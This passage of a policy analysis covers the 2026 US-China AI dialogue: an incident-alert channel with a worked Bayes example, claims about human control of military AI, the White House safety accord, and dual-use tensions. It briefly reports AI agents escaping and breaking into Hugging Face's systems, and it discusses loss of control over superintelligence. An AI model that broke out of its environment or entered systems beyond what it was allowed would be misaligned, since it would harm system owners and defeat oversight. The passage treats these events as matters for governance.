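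A low threshold would produce many alerts about minor events, which officials might stop reading carefully, while a high one could delay the warning until the damage was done. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the two countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also proposes rules on how quickly a government must report, what it must share and what happens if it fails to. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that there had been too little time in September for such details.

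Triolo thinks the channel would also need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would send some incidents straight to the two leaders, including any that affected nuclear command systems. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

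Triolo expects the channel to last only if the governments protect the sensitive information that passes through it. An alert that an agent has escaped might reveal how capable an unreleased model is, or which software flaw the agent used. But if the sender leaves out the flaw, the recipient may be unable to block the agent. As a compromise, the sender could immediately share the affected addresses and the time of the intrusion, but withhold the details of the model. The two governments have not said whether they plan anything like this.

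A short calculation shows why domestic reporting matters so much. Suppose a state discovers an intrusion that came from its rival's territory and puts the chance that the rival's government ordered it at 30 percent. Let a be the share of accidents that the rival reports through the channel, and f the share of deliberate attacks that it passes off as accidents. If an alert arrives, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, puts the chance of a deliberate attack at

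0.3f / (0.3f + 0.7a).

If no alert arrives, the chance is

0.3(1 − f) / (0.3(1 − f) + 0.7(1 − a)).

The values below are illustrative.

| The rival's behavior | a | f | Suspicion after an alert | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports most accidents, seldom lies | 0.9 | 0.2 | 9% | 77% |
| Misses most accidents, seldom lies | 0.3 | 0.2 | 22% | 33% |
| Reports most accidents, often lies | 0.9 | 0.6 | 22% | 63% |

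When the channel works well, an alert is very reassuring, but silence becomes more alarming than it was before the channel existed. An honest government could look guilty because one of its companies had failed to report an accident. If companies report little, as in the middle row, neither an alert nor silence reveals much. If the rival lies, as in the last row, a false alert lowers a state's suspicion of a real attack from 30 to 22 percent, so the state should keep investigating even after the rival has explained.

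The channel is harder to use for attacks by criminals, which Bessent also wants it to cover. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see who runs it, so requiring developers to report incidents would miss most such attacks. The government of the model's country of origin might know less about the attack than the victim does.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let SI act on its own in "major military actions," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

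VOA points out that that agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry's account names no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but Beijing has not committed to his version in anything it published.

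Bessent's words also leave the scope open. "Any military decisions" would include the choice of a supply route, while "major military actions" might mean only the start of a campaign. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve the whole operation at once. If one approval could cover the operation, an officer could approve a war plan and leave the decisions on a thousand targets to software. Requiring approval for each strike would change little in US practice, because a person already approves each strike that Maven proposes. Required approval would not have corrected the outdated database entry that led to the strike on the school at Minab.

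Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He said the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He also thought analysts still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Such scenarios could help negotiators replace the phrase "human involvement" with a more exact requirement, such as a minimum review time or a specific decision that software may not make.

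Meanwhile, *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on September 30 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. In June, Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability in military decisions, but Congress has not passed them. If it did, the bills would legally bind American commanders, regardless of what the two presidents had said in Shenzhen.

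By November 28, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

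### Whether the dialogue met in November

On November 10, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

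Outside experts expected less. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

Five days after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due in November, so their meeting was apparently not the dialogue itself. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed November 27 as the date. As of December 4, no report had been found that the dialogue took place. The governments may have postponed it or held it without publicity, and any results are unknown. Trump and Xi were expected to have another chance to meet later in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

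### Appeals to slow down and the White House accord

Some calls for restraint came from the people building the models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two proposals required cooperation from other companies and governments.

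In November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the theory of deterrence by sabotage and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay. According to VOA, he finds it "hard to imagine" that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Wang asked AI researchers to leave the industry's "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who shared the essay, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

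The administration refused to slow the industry down. Bessent said in September that OpenAI's managers, not a group of agents, were responsible for the Hugging Face incident, and that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. A company that did so alone would probably lose ground to its competitors, which is why Amodei's plan calls for coordination. The day after the White House announced the dialogue with China, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Roytburg had already noted that Trump's officials were negotiating over guardrails that he rejected in public (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

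Trump's two positions are easier to reconcile in terms of the game. He has often argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China lead. This objection concerns S, the payoff from restraining alone, so it would not apply to a rule that China also obeyed. But after Shenzhen he told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules only if they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. Even perfect verification would not address that objection, because it concerns R, the payoff from mutual restraint. Trump may therefore accept joint rules that cost little but reject any that would noticeably slow the industry.

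His administration has instead asked companies to regulate themselves. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord with the White House. On December 3 officials and the companies set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
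| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls; aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened at Hugging Face. They could help a company notice an accident early. However, the published dates include no duty to report an accident to the government, so the accord does not yet provide the domestic reporting that an incident channel needs. The accord also does not limit how capable a model may be or how soon a company may release it.

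### Who gains from talking

American critics worry that China would use negotiations to catch up. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind, then uses that claim to win concessions. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks under President Barack Obama, where Washington later concluded that the agreements had disadvantaged American companies. Remler wants any talks to be based on a clear view of American interests.

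A critic can also argue that China would sign an agreement and cheat, but the harm from cheating would depend on what the agreement covers. If the two countries limited the size of their models and China secretly broke the limit, the United States might lose its lead. If they set up a channel for reporting incidents and China failed to report an accident, the United States would know no less than it does today, unless it had come to rely on the channel and neglected its own investigations.

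Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Such a dialogue does not require the United States to trust China, since even a hostile government may prefer to learn about an accident before it becomes a crisis.

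The two countries also disagree about what they are racing for. Scott Kennedy of CSIS said the United States is focused on achieving AGI, while Chinese leaders see several races and concentrate on spreading AI through manufacturing and other industries. Many Americans suspect China's focus on industry is a pretense. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described their fear of a Chinese AGI program "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Remler doubts that China has chosen to stay behind, because leaders of its top laboratories have complained openly about a shortage of computing power.

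A joint pause on AGI is unattractive to American officials whether they believe that China isn't trying to build AGI or that it has a secret program to do so. In the first case, China would give up little and the United States a great deal. In the second, the United States might stop while China continued. Chinese officials could answer that the country leading the race has the greater duty to slow down, since American companies are the ones creating the danger.

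Yuyuan Tantian was more hopeful after its interviews in both countries. It thought both governments were now willing to cooperate and only needed to work out how. It wanted China to take a full part in the discussions and more countries to have a say. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out arrangements with China while Washington moved more slowly. A state government cannot speak for American intelligence agencies or the armed forces, so such experiments would help mainly with company reporting and testing.

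### How dual use affected the talks

AI and the chips it runs on have both civilian and military uses, which at first made agreement harder. The chips that Washington withheld also had ordinary business uses, so Chinese officials in Geneva could treat American concern about AI as part of a commercial struggle. Americans found it hard to see a Chinese program to put AI into factories as purely commercial, because it could also produce models and expertise for an army.

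AI's dual use later helped persuade the two governments to resume talks. A military laboratory would probably have kept a cyberweapon like Mythos secret, but Anthropic, a company with customers, announced what the model could do. Both governments then had to consider their own exposure. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also built with a commercial company's models, so neither country can prevent such accidents by controlling only its armed forces.

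The result has been a set of promises about information and conduct, with almost nothing about capability.

| Subject of the promise | What a state would give up | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Letting a machine decide to launch | On the narrower reading, use AI for warning and planning |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Some secrecy about accidents | Train and release any model |
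| Exchange of testing practices, as Bessent expected it | Some of its knowledge about testing | Release a model that fails the tests |
| Human involvement in major military actions, as Bessent described it | Fully autonomous major operations | Let software find targets, rank them and draft plans |

Neither state has accepted limits on training, on the power of its models or on their use in cyber operations, so the talks have done little to lower T, the advantage a state could gain by racing alone. The talks could raise p, each state's estimate of how likely its rival is to restrain itself, if alerts are honest and prompt. They could also keep p from falling suddenly after an accident that looks like an attack. Bessent said that competition would continue regardless.

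Testing before release is the subject most likely to change this. In his Caixin article, Gilad Abiri, the critic of deregulation, proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A shared rule that models must pass certain tests before release would restrain companies in a way that exchanging test methods alone would not, because a company might have to withhold a product that was ready to sell. A government could partly check compliance by running the tests on the finished product, but this would reveal nothing about models that the other country kept for its own use.
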